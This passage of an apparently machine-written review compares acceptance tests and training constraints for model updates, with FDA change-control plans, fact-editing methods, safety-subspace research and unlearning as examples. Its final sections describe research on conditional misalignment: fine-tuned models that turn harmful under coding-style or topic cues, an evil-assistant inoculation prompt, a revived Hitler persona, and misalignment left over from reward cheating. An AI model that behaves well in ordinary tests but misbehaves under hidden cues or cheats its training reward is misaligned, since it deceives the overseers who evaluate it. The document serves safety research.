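Sampling noise was a bigger problem than selection bias. Adding only the bootstrap bound to the naive rule cut false improvements from 19.1% to 7.0%, while adding only cross-fitting cut them to 10.8%. Using the bound and the margin together, without cross-fitting, cut them to 2.7%. The naive estimate of the gain was too high by only 0.0034 on average here. Cross-fitting mattered more in another collection of 11 datasets, where Sunaryono raised the number of candidates from 173 to 11,249. The share of false improvements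 rose from 3.4% to 9.2% without cross-fitting and from 1.2% to 3.4% with it.

A medical application shows how much depends on the score. Across 12 tasks, 453 of the 2,266 updates that the naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 that BRIDGE accepted. However, the data came from only six sources, and a comparison across sources found no significant difference. BRIDGE's updates also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding 91 correct alarms and 197 false ones. The updates counted as improvements because one correct alarm offset four false ones in the score. A hospital that couldn't follow up four times as many patients would need a different score.

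These are all conventional prediction tasks on tabular data. Most of the candidates were different decision thresholds or mixtures of small models, and none was a language model. The statistical argument also applies to language models, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

### STABLE

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, applied a test to updates of a language model. They built on SEAL, a system in which a language model proposes its own training edits. Each edit produces a LoRA adapter, and STABLE tests the adapter before merging it into the model. The test uses anchor questions, which come from facts edited earlier in the sequence. The developer picks one of three measures:

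- **Lost accuracy** is the drop in the share of anchor questions answered correctly, as judged by another language model. Like any average, it can hide negative flips.
- **Added bits** measures lost confidence. Each model answers the anchor questions, and the measure compares how many bits per token each needs to encode its own answers. An increase of 0.08 means the new model gives its tokens about 95% of the probability that the old model gave to its own. A model that is confidently wrong can pass.
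- **KL divergence** compares the two models on answers that the model with the adapter wrote.

If an adapter exceeds the limit, STABLE multiplies it by a factor between 0.1 and 1, searching for the largest factor that passes with five evaluations per edit. It rejects the adapter only if no factor works, so it combines testing with repair.

Hoy and Celik tested Qwen2.5-7B on passages with factual questions. They did 12 runs of eight edits for each setting. The next table counts the decisions on the second to eighth edits, since the first had no earlier edit to protect. The last two columns show average accuracy on the questions about all eight edits, before any editing and at the end of the run.

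| Measure and limit | Merged in full | Shrunk | Rejected | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy, 10 points | 51 | 33 | 0 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Lost accuracy, 7 points | 43 | 41 | 0 | 33.5 | 38.5 |
| Added bits, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | 32.2 | 34.9 |
| Added bits, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | 33.3 | 35.1 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 bits | 60 | 15 | 9 | 32.6 | 34.5 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 bits | 42 | 25 | 17 | 32.0 | 29.5 |

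The accuracy test did best. Hoy and Celik report a cumulative improvement of 40%, which is the sum of the gains on the eight edits, so the average gain is about 5 percentage points per edit. A stricter test gave a worse final model here, as the strictest KL limit left the model less accurate than it was before any editing.

The evidence is too uncertain to establish the conclusion supporters of testing would like to draw, that developers should measure the behaviour they care about instead of a proxy such as KL divergence. In the best run for each measure, the model drifted by a similar amount, 1.35 to 1.56 bits per token, while accuracy gains ranged from about 2 to 5 points. But accuracy on each edit typically has a standard error of 6 to 9 points, so the ranking of the measures could be due to chance. The main results also show only the better of two settings for each measure, which may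 slightly inflate the reported gains.

A more basic gap is that Hoy and Celik don't report results for a sequence of edits made without a test, so they can't show how much forgetting STABLE prevented. The accuracy test never rejected an edit outright, so their results also provide little evidence about the value of falling back to the old model.

### Slow decline through approved updates

A test that allows small losses can let them add up over many updates. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% when US regulators approved it. If each update could lose up to 2 percentage points from the previous version, five updates could bring sensitivity down to 77% without any of them failing the test. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved.

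Feng and colleagues simulated bio-creep in medical software. In their first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. The test allowed a loss of up to 5 points on one measure if the other improved, so each step was acceptable, but every two steps left both measures 1.25 points lower. In their second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

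The table shows the average sensitivity and specificity, in percent, of the final approved model under four policies. The policies differ in which earlier models a new version has to match.

| New version compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8 / 78.7 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Last approved model only | 71.5 / 71.9 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| First approved model only | 77.9 / 77.8 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
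| All earlier approved models | 77.8 / 78.1 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

Comparing only with the last model allowed the steady decline. Comparing only with the first model prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it let the model lose much of what it had gained, because the first model was easy to match. Only the comparison with all earlier approved models did well in both simulations.

That last policy also limits how many bad updates get through by luck. If a developer tests 20 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average. Feng and colleagues therefore give the policy an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and that amount becomes available again once the test is old enough. In the simulations, this kept the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

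The extra caution slows down good updates. When every proposed version was 4 points better than the current one, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under this policy, 77.1% under one that compared each version only with the last model, and 79.0% under one that approved every update. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest having human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

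Their guarantee requires newly collected data for each test, since reusing a test set creates other problems. It also requires the ranking of the models to stay fairly stable over time. In a simulation where the ranking kept changing, the policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original model would have scored 77.3%.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical regulation also uses acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved AI device must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. If the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can make them later without a new application.

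According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer may make. The second is a protocol for developing and testing them, including the acceptance criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

A manufacturer that decides not to release a planned update hasn't broken the plan, so it can always keep the old version. But releasing an update that failed the criteria would probably require a new application, and selling the device without one could lead to seizure or a court injunction. A developer without such a plan can lower the threshold after seeing a disappointing result, which makes the test meaningless.

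Whether a plan prevents bio-creep depends on its criteria. A fixed minimum, such as 87% sensitivity, keeps the model from falling below that level but lets it lose later gains. A criterion that compares each version only with the last one allows a slow decline. The FDA has a safeguard against decline from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

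One example is SleepStageML, Beacon's program for identifying sleep stages. Its plan allows changes to the machine-learning model and to the processing before and after it, as long as the aim is to improve performance. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* quotes an observer who saw potential in these plans but suspected that manufacturers might be slow to use them, as they had been with an earlier FDA programme for outside reviewers.

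The FDA issued its current guidance on 18 August 2025, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk reported in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance and covers the three main routes to market. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but an authorised plan is part of the device's approval. Other countries may follow. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

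The rules for devices that use language models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

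## Which approach controls side effects better

Constraining an update can reduce its side effects, but the developer still has to test the update to find out whether the constraint worked. Testing alone can only screen out bad updates, not improve them. Suppose 20 of every 100 unconstrained updates do acceptably little damage. With a perfect test, the developer would release those 20 and reject the other 80, so users would never get a damaged model but would miss most of the improvements. If a constraint raised the number of acceptable updates to 80, a developer without a test would release all 100, including the 20 damaged ones. With both the constraint and the test, the developer would release only the 80 acceptable updates.

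A constraint's value therefore depends on how many more updates it makes acceptable and how much of the intended change it blocks. Constraints worked well in most of the experiments described so far, but many of those experiments were short and measured only the behaviour the constraint was built to protect.

### Projections over thousands of edits

AlphaEdit's projection preserves old outputs only approximately, because it treats very small eigenvalues as zero, so every edit still changes those outputs slightly. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage and measure it as

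$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$$

where Δ is the sum of all the edits so far. In the two-weight model with reference inputs (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), raising the second weight by 1 changed each reference output by 0.05. Twenty such edits in the same direction would change each output by 1, about as much as the original output itself.

As Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than that of MEMIT, an older editor that limits leakage with a penalty. AlphaEdit has no such penalty, so nothing limits the leakage that gets past its projection.

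Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, which gives leakage many more chances to build up than in AlphaEdit's main tests. There, Fang and colleagues made edits 100 at a time, so 2,000 edits changed the weights only 20 times. This difference may explain why Liu and colleagues' finding seems to contradict AlphaEdit's results, in which Llama 3 kept its general skills through 3,000 edits.

Their editor, BetaEdit, makes two repairs. It puts the penalty back, inside the projection:

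$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta P)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

It also rebuilds the projector P every 1,000 edits so that P covers the newly edited facts as well as the original ones. Protecting earlier edits also helps the model's general skills, because it keeps the total weight change small. Two changes of length 1 add up to a change of length 2 if they point the same way, but about 1.4 if they are perpendicular. Liu and colleagues prove that an editor that takes past edits into account makes a smaller total weight change, provided that the edits don't point in opposite directions. Doubling the strength of MEMIT's penalty, or protecting random facts instead of the edited ones, also reduced the weight change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

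The table shows results for Llama 3. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of edits that succeeded and the second is the percentage of other facts the model still got right. The scoring is stricter than AlphaEdit's, since the right answer has to be the model's top choice. All three editing methods took earlier edits into account.

| Editor | Counterfact, 5,000 edits | Counterfact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
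|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 / 21.6 | 0.3 / 21.8 | 37.8 / 37.2 |
| MEMIT | 87.1 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 | 93.2 / 44.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 89.0 / 15.1 | 73.2 / 10.2 | 96.6 / 43.9 |

Of MEMIT, AlphaEdit and BetaEdit, only BetaEdit kept the model working through 10,000 Counterfact edits. On ZsRE, MEMIT did almost as well with a penalty and no projection. On GPT-J, however, AlphaEdit, which uses a projection, kept the model working for more edits than MEMIT did on both datasets, so neither a penalty nor a projection is reliably better at keeping a model working. Removing either of BetaEdit's two repairs caused Llama 3 to break within 5,000 Counterfact edits.

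Even BetaEdit had large side effects. After 10,000 Counterfact edits, the share of other facts near the edits that Llama 3 got right had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell much less, from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. A developer who used only MMLU as an acceptance test, with a tolerance of 3 points, would have approved the model even though it had lost more than half of those nearby facts.

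BetaEdit's success also depends on where the editor attaches each fact. In the results above, it attached each fact to its subject, and every edit had a different subject. When Liu and colleagues instead attached facts to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", only 54.7% of edits succeeded after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000. They expect similar trouble when a developer edits several facts about one subject.

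### Whether safety has directions of its own

Fact editors protect a list of facts. To protect refusals in the same way, a developer needs weight directions that matter for safety but not for the new task. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and found none specific to safety.

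They first identified a candidate "safety subspace" in a common way, by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and taking the largest directions in the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths data in which 20% of the examples were harmful, and projected the resulting weight changes using those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the projection should have affected harmfulness more than maths.

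| Qwen2.5-3B | School maths (%) | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61 | 1.47 |
| Full update | 73 | 1.99 |
| Projection with half of the alignment directions | 65 | 1.69 |
| Projection with random directions, same number | 64 | 1.57 |

Using the alignment directions removed about two-thirds of the gain in maths and somewhat more than half of the added harm. Random directions did no worse, and arguably better. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. In safety-trained models released by their developers, harmful fine-tuning shared more directions with useful fine-tuning than with safety training. They conclude that these directions are simply the ones where weight changes have large effects of any kind.

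This is strong evidence against repairing a finished update by projection. It fits the earlier result for SafeLoRA, a repair of this type that kept harmful replies down but removed the gain in maths. It is weaker evidence against projecting during training. Projecting afterwards deletes part of the solution, but when a developer blocks some directions from the start, the model can still learn the task another way, as happened in the two-weight model when only the second weight moved.

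NSPO, the projection method for safety training, is a partial counterexample. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer while restricting updates to directions that general skills hardly use, so safety training didn't need the directions those skills depend on. GuardSpace uses the same idea to protect safety while a model learns a new task, by projecting the task's LoRA updates into a null space.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, argue that safety looks entangled with everything else partly because researchers describe the weights in unhelpful coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, works as follows:

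1. Run harmful prompts with refusals through the model, and collect the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which those inputs vary most, and rewrite the layer's weight matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are these directions. This changes the description of the layer without changing its behaviour.
3. For every entry of WU, measure how steeply the loss on the refusals changes with that entry.
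4. Freeze the 10% of entries with the steepest slopes and train the rest on the new task.

When a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with no weights frozen, 53.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing half of them reduced it to 18.4%. With WSR-Tune, freezing 10% reduced it to 14.7%.

The change of coordinates made less difference in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version Meta itself had trained for safety. After plain fine-tuning on school maths, 20.8% of attacks succeeded. Freezing the most important ordinary weights cut this to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune cut it to 6.9% but lowered maths accuracy by another 1.4 points. Most of the benefit in that model therefore came from choosing carefully what to freeze.

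These findings are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues show that none of the sets of directions they tried affects only safety, while WSR-Tune relies only on finding some weights that matter a lot for refusals and that the new task doesn't need. A developer can often find such weights, but the protection will probably restrict useful learning when a task needs the same ones.

### Updates that curve towards sensitive directions

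Fine-tuning that avoids safety-sensitive directions at the start may not keep avoiding them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen.

Suppose a measures movement in a direction that the new task uses, b measures movement in a direction that safety depends on, and the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab. At the start both are zero and the slope is −1 for a and 0 for b, so the first training step changes only a. The slope for b equals a, so as a grows, training pushes b down. After training time t (the number of steps times their size), a is about t and b is about −t²/2. If the safety loss is ½b², the damage is about t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does about 16 times as much damage.

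The general argument has the same form. Early in training, the weights have moved by about

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

where g is the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The theorem needs three conditions:

- Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions and very little on the rest.
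- The starting gradient g has almost no component along those directions.
- The vector Hg does have a component along them. Its size, weighted by the Fisher information, is γ.

The movement in sensitive directions then grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. The proof also assumes a smooth loss, plain gradient descent in very small steps, and a starting model that is already optimal on the safety behaviour, though a weaker version of the last assumption is enough. The result holds only for a short time after training starts.

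Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under these conditions, but if γ is zero, the theorem predicts no such drift. They say computing the curvature in large models currently takes too much computation, so how often the third condition holds is unknown. Their main experiments support other parts of the account but don't test the fourth-power law itself. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, the Fisher information for safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between the weight change and those directions was usually larger for the datasets that made models more harmful, with one exception. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship.

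The theorem describes training without a projection, so it doesn't prove that projections fail. In the example, a developer who removed the b part of every gradient would keep b at exactly zero, even with a projector computed only once. But the sensitive directions may change as the weights move, and a fixed projector can miss the new ones. Springer and colleagues say that projections need continual updating for this reason, and cite GuardSpace as an example of this kind of defence.

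Frequent updating probably answers much of the objection, but the best evidence comes from a related problem, protecting general skills from safety training. The projection Sun and colleagues used for this worked only when they kept recomputing the reference gradients, which made training noticeably longer.

The fourth-power growth in damage also affects when to test. If this growth held for a whole training run, the damage halfway through would be only a sixteenth of the final amount. A developer who tests an early checkpoint and then trains further could approve the update before most of the harm appears, so the acceptance test has to use the finished candidate.

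### How much careful training prevents

Some of the damage that constraints prevent may come from careless training, such as too high a learning rate or too many passes over the data. A fair comparison therefore needs a well-tuned version of plain fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each method to balance task performance and safety, and plain fine-tuning looks much better in their results than it usually does.

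After plain fine-tuning on school maths, only 3.6% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. Seven of the eight earlier safeguards tested left the model less safe than plain fine-tuning did. Five of the seven were within about 3 points of plain fine-tuning, and the smallest gaps may be noise. The other two, which freeze "safety neurons", let about 38% of attacks succeed. RESTA, which adds a safety correction to the finished weights, was the only earlier method that helped, lowering the attack success rate to 1.8%. WSR-Tune lowered it to 2.7%.

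Safeguards helped more when plain fine-tuning did more damage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, six of the eight earlier methods had clearly lower attack rates than the 20.8% of plain fine-tuning. But the three safest of these reduced maths accuracy from 41% to 20% or less, which suggests that they worked largely by preventing the model from changing. WSR-Tune combined safety and accuracy much better, with a 6.9% attack rate and 39% accuracy.

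Side effects also depend on whether the training data is harmful. When Chen and colleagues added 10% harmful data to the maths set, 87.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the same Qwen model after plain fine-tuning. The two studies used different attacks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Careful settings can reduce accidental damage, but harmful examples teach the model the wrong behaviour directly.

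The choice of harmless examples matters too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions, with the same learning rate, number of passes and optimiser each time. They varied only the examples, which they chose by the size of the gradient each one produced in the original model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

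| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Large gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, where the original model would have written much more. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better in a longer series of tasks, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Bach and colleagues tried gradient clipping, a standard optimiser setting that caps the size of each step, and found it insufficient. Good settings therefore don't fully replace checking the data.

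Careful training had a more encouraging result on a much larger model. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) aimed to make NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 better at long programming tasks without changing its other abilities. They used a very low learning rate, one pass over the data, and a LoRA adapter with fewer than 0.05% as many weights as the model. They trained the model to imitate a stronger model's actions, such as commands and submissions, but not its reasoning. They also penalized drift in the model's reasoning, but the penalty never made up more than 0.5% of the loss. Sandha and colleagues think the small update and the choice of what to imitate mattered most.

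The resulting model scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 63.3% for the original in the same test setup. On six tests of general abilities, its largest drop was 0.4 points. Longer training didn't help. On a subset of 67 tasks, the released checkpoint solved 52.5 on average, while later checkpoints solved 51 and then 49. The later figures come from single runs, so the decline could be due to chance. None of the reported tests measures refusals, so they provide little evidence about safety.

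Models store weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase much of a very small update. Rounding the Nemotron weights for release erased about two-thirds of the update. Sandha and colleagues dealt with this by computing the training loss on the rounded weights. When they trained a second adapter with the same data and settings but ignored the rounding, the merged model scored 63.5%, practically the same as the original, even though its weights had moved just as far as those of the successful model. Limiting the size of an update can therefore remove the intended improvement along with the side effects, and in this case only a test of the finished model revealed the loss.

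### What the safeguards cost

Evaluation can take more computing than training. The main Nemotron update took 2.94 hours on eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, or 23.5 GPU-hours. One run of Terminal-Bench took about five hours on two of these GPUs, and the reported score averages four runs, so this benchmark alone took about 40 GPU-hours. Sandha and colleagues say that evaluation used most of their computing budget, and they ran the full set of benchmarks only on the models they released. They therefore can't say whether another checkpoint would have had fewer side effects.

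Testing for side effects is imprecise when a benchmark has few tasks. Terminal-Bench has 89, so if they are a sample of the programming tasks users care about, a score of 69% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't make up for having few tasks. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many tasks. Tests with short answers are much cheaper to run, but they may not cover what an agent does over several hours.

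Constraints often take little compute by comparison. Among the methods described earlier, the increase in training time ranged from almost none for a KL penalty to roughly a doubling for the chance constraint, not counting any runs needed to find the right constraint strength.

A simple calculation shows when a constraint is worth its price. Let T be the cost of training a candidate, E the cost of testing it, and p the chance that it passes. If the developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, each accepted update costs (T + E)/p on average. If a constraint multiplies the training cost by c and raises the chance of passing to q, the average becomes (cT + E)/q. The constraint saves money when

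$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{cT+E}{T+E}$$

In the Nemotron figures, T is 23.5 GPU-hours and E is 40. If a constraint adds a fairly large 60% to training time, the right side is 1.22. If 40% of unconstrained candidates pass, the constraint saves compute overall once 49% of the constrained ones do. If testing took no compute, 64% would have to pass. Tests that take a lot of compute therefore strengthen the case for constraining training, since every failed candidate wastes a test as well as a training run.

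The calculation leaves out the value of having the old model as a fallback, and it assumes that the test is always correct. If the test can be wrong, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad candidate passes by luck, which favours whichever method needs fewer attempts.

### What a fair comparison would involve

Kim and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they test constraints alongside methods that repair the finished weights. But they score every resulting model and don't measure the effect of rejecting the bad ones and keeping the old model. The experiments on the acceptance tests BRIDGE and STABLE include no constrained training. None of the three studies compares a constraint with an acceptance test on the same budget.

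An experiment that did so would take the same proposed updates through four procedures:

- **Plain training:** tune the learning rate and the number of steps, then release the result.
- **Constraint only:** train with a penalty, projection or limit, then release the result.
- **Test only:** train freely, test, and try again after a failure until the budget runs out. If nothing passes, keep the old model.
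- **Both:** train with the constraint, then test and retry in the same way.

Each procedure should get the same number of GPU-hours, including time spent tuning the constraint, running the tests and retraining after failures. Each should also get the same labelled examples. The developer could use them to build a constraint, use them to run a test, or split them between the two. This choice matters because examples of rare failures are often scarcer than computing time.

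The researchers would then judge the model each procedure leaves in service, using data that none of the procedures had seen. They should report the gain on the new task, the negative flips on old tasks, and the share of harmful requests that succeed. A procedure that keeps the old model should be scored as no gain and no new damage, because otherwise a test that rejects nearly every update would look excellent. The updates should include harmless data, partly harmful data, and long series of changes to one model, since the evidence so far differs so much between these cases.

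The experiment would need many updates because serious damage may be uncommon. Researchers would need about 435 updates per procedure to distinguish one that releases a damaged model 5% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. This is feasible for small models. Training for all four procedures would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, excluding testing and retries, at the rate Kaczér and colleagues give (100 fine-tuning runs in about 80 GPU-hours).

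Comparing "constraint only" with "both" would be the most useful for developers, because it would show how much damage testing can still detect after constrained training. It would probably detect some. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, two of the safeguards produced models that failed about ten times as often as models trained with plain fine-tuning, and an ordinary test of refusals would have exposed the problem in both models.

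## Inputs and later updates that neither safeguard covered

Constraints and acceptance tests each rely on a reference set of inputs. A test can catch damaged refusals if its set includes harmful requests, but side effects on inputs that nobody thought to include are harder to catch. If both sets lack the same kind of input, the constraint doesn't stop behaviour on that input from changing, and the test doesn't measure the change.

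Using both safeguards then adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose a constraint fails to prevent 10% of serious side effects, and a test used alone would miss 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 1% of the side effects reach users, but up to 10% do if they fail on the same inputs.

### An uncovered input in the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, the reference set contains only the input (1, 0), and the developer wants to raise the output on (1, 1) from 2 to 3. Suppose users also send the input (0, 1), for which the old model correctly returns 1.

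| Update | Change in weights | Output change on (1, 0), covered | Output change on (0, 1), uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalty, strength 3 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Projection | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Any update that reaches the target must raise the two weights by a total of 1, so protecting the first weight moves the change to the second. The earlier acceptance test allowed a shift of 0.1 on the reference input, so it accepts only the projection, the update with the largest side effect on (0, 1).

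This example does not establish a general rule. On (1, 0.1), an uncovered input that resembles the reference input, the free update moves the output by 0.55, the penalised update by 0.28 and the projected update by 0.1. A large model's weights can also change in far more directions, so a constraint may push the change into directions that affect the output on few inputs.

If the reference set included (0, 1) as well as (1, 0), the test would reject every update that reaches the target. The output on (1, 1) is always the sum of the outputs on those two inputs, so it can't rise by 1 while each of them stays within 0.1 of its old value. The developer would at least find out that the requested change conflicts with the old behaviour.

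### When the same questions constrain and test

Machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific harmful knowledge, offers a real case of a shared reference set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) applied three existing unlearning methods to Mistral-7B, using 50 harmful examples on topics such as drugs and weapons. To preserve harmless knowledge, all three also trained the model on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One method, GAKL, did this with a KL penalty. Following earlier work, Ko and colleagues then used TruthfulQA to check that the model was still useful.

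They also wrote 161 harmless questions around keywords from the harmful examples. If an example explained how to mix a bomb, a harmless question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. None of the original model's answers scored 1.

| Method | TruthfulQA, before and after (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) | Nearby harmless questions scoring 1 (%) |
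|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 56.0 → 60.7 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 38.5 |
| GAKL (KL penalty) | 56.0 → 58.1 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 75.2 |
| NPOGD | 56.0 → 57.5 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 31.7 |

A developer who tested only on TruthfulQA would have concluded that the KL penalty worked, since the score went up. Testing on MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended conversations out of 10, would have revealed some of the damage, since that score fell from 6.7 to 5.5. Unlearning is an unusually harsh update because these methods deliberately raise the loss on the harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning probably does less damage to nearby knowledge.

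Ko and colleagues tried to repair these failures in LLMU by adding failed questions to the reference set. They trained a second model to search for prompts that produced bad answers, added 600 of these to the set and repeated the unlearning. The average score on those 600 prompts rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and new searches kept finding new failures over three rounds. The search keeps only prompts that fail, so it doesn't measure how common the remaining gaps are. When they instead fine-tuned the unlearned model on the failed questions with a KL objective, its answers improved, but 90% of its responses to the original harmful prompts were harmful again.

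*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar losses in models that accept images. A failure in these models can depend on the combination of a picture and a question, so a reference set has even more to cover.

### Conditional misalignment

Sometimes the input that neither safeguard covers is an ordinary question with an unusual cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three interventions that other researchers had proposed against emergent misalignment. For each one, they first used eight standard open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and then prompts that resembled the bad training data.

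Dubiński and colleagues tested the first intervention, diluting bad data with good data, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. They then added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's question) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%. The misaligned answers included harmful advice and extreme views on topics unrelated to code.

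The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, a GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip instead.

The second intervention was to train on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, while the original model gave none. Three trained models gave 800 answers each, so 0.41% is only about ten answers. This is weak evidence of a practical danger, but it shows that the misalignment survived in code-like contexts.

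The effect was larger in earlier work at Anthropic, where models had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat prompts removed the models' misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The third intervention was inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model later gave misaligned answers in response to harmless prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code.

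A prompt can bring out behaviour that it forbids. In one experiment, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when questions used a particular format, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character. Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when answering questions in that format. But a prompt that told them never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

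Inoculation worked better when the training data came from the model itself. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the data. Including written reasoning in the training data also cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%.

### What this means for constraints and tests

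Dubiński and colleagues didn't test penalties or projections, so their results don't show that these methods hide misalignment too. Their findings apply most directly to the selected safe data that Kaczér and colleagues recommended, since adding such data is also a form of dilution.

Whether a constraint would do better probably depends on which inputs it covers. The KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested acts on the fine-tuning examples, so it might limit misalignment in the same context as the bad data. A projection built from general chat prompts may leave the model's behaviour in code-like contexts free to change. The model could then behave much as it does after dilution, well on ordinary questions but badly when the cue is present.

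The existing data don't show whether broad misalignment survived the KL penalty in the 7B model trained on insecure code. The model still gave misaligned answers to 25.7% of held-out coding tasks, but that figure measures only the narrow behaviour in the training data. Finding out would require asking the general questions again with a coding-style prompt.

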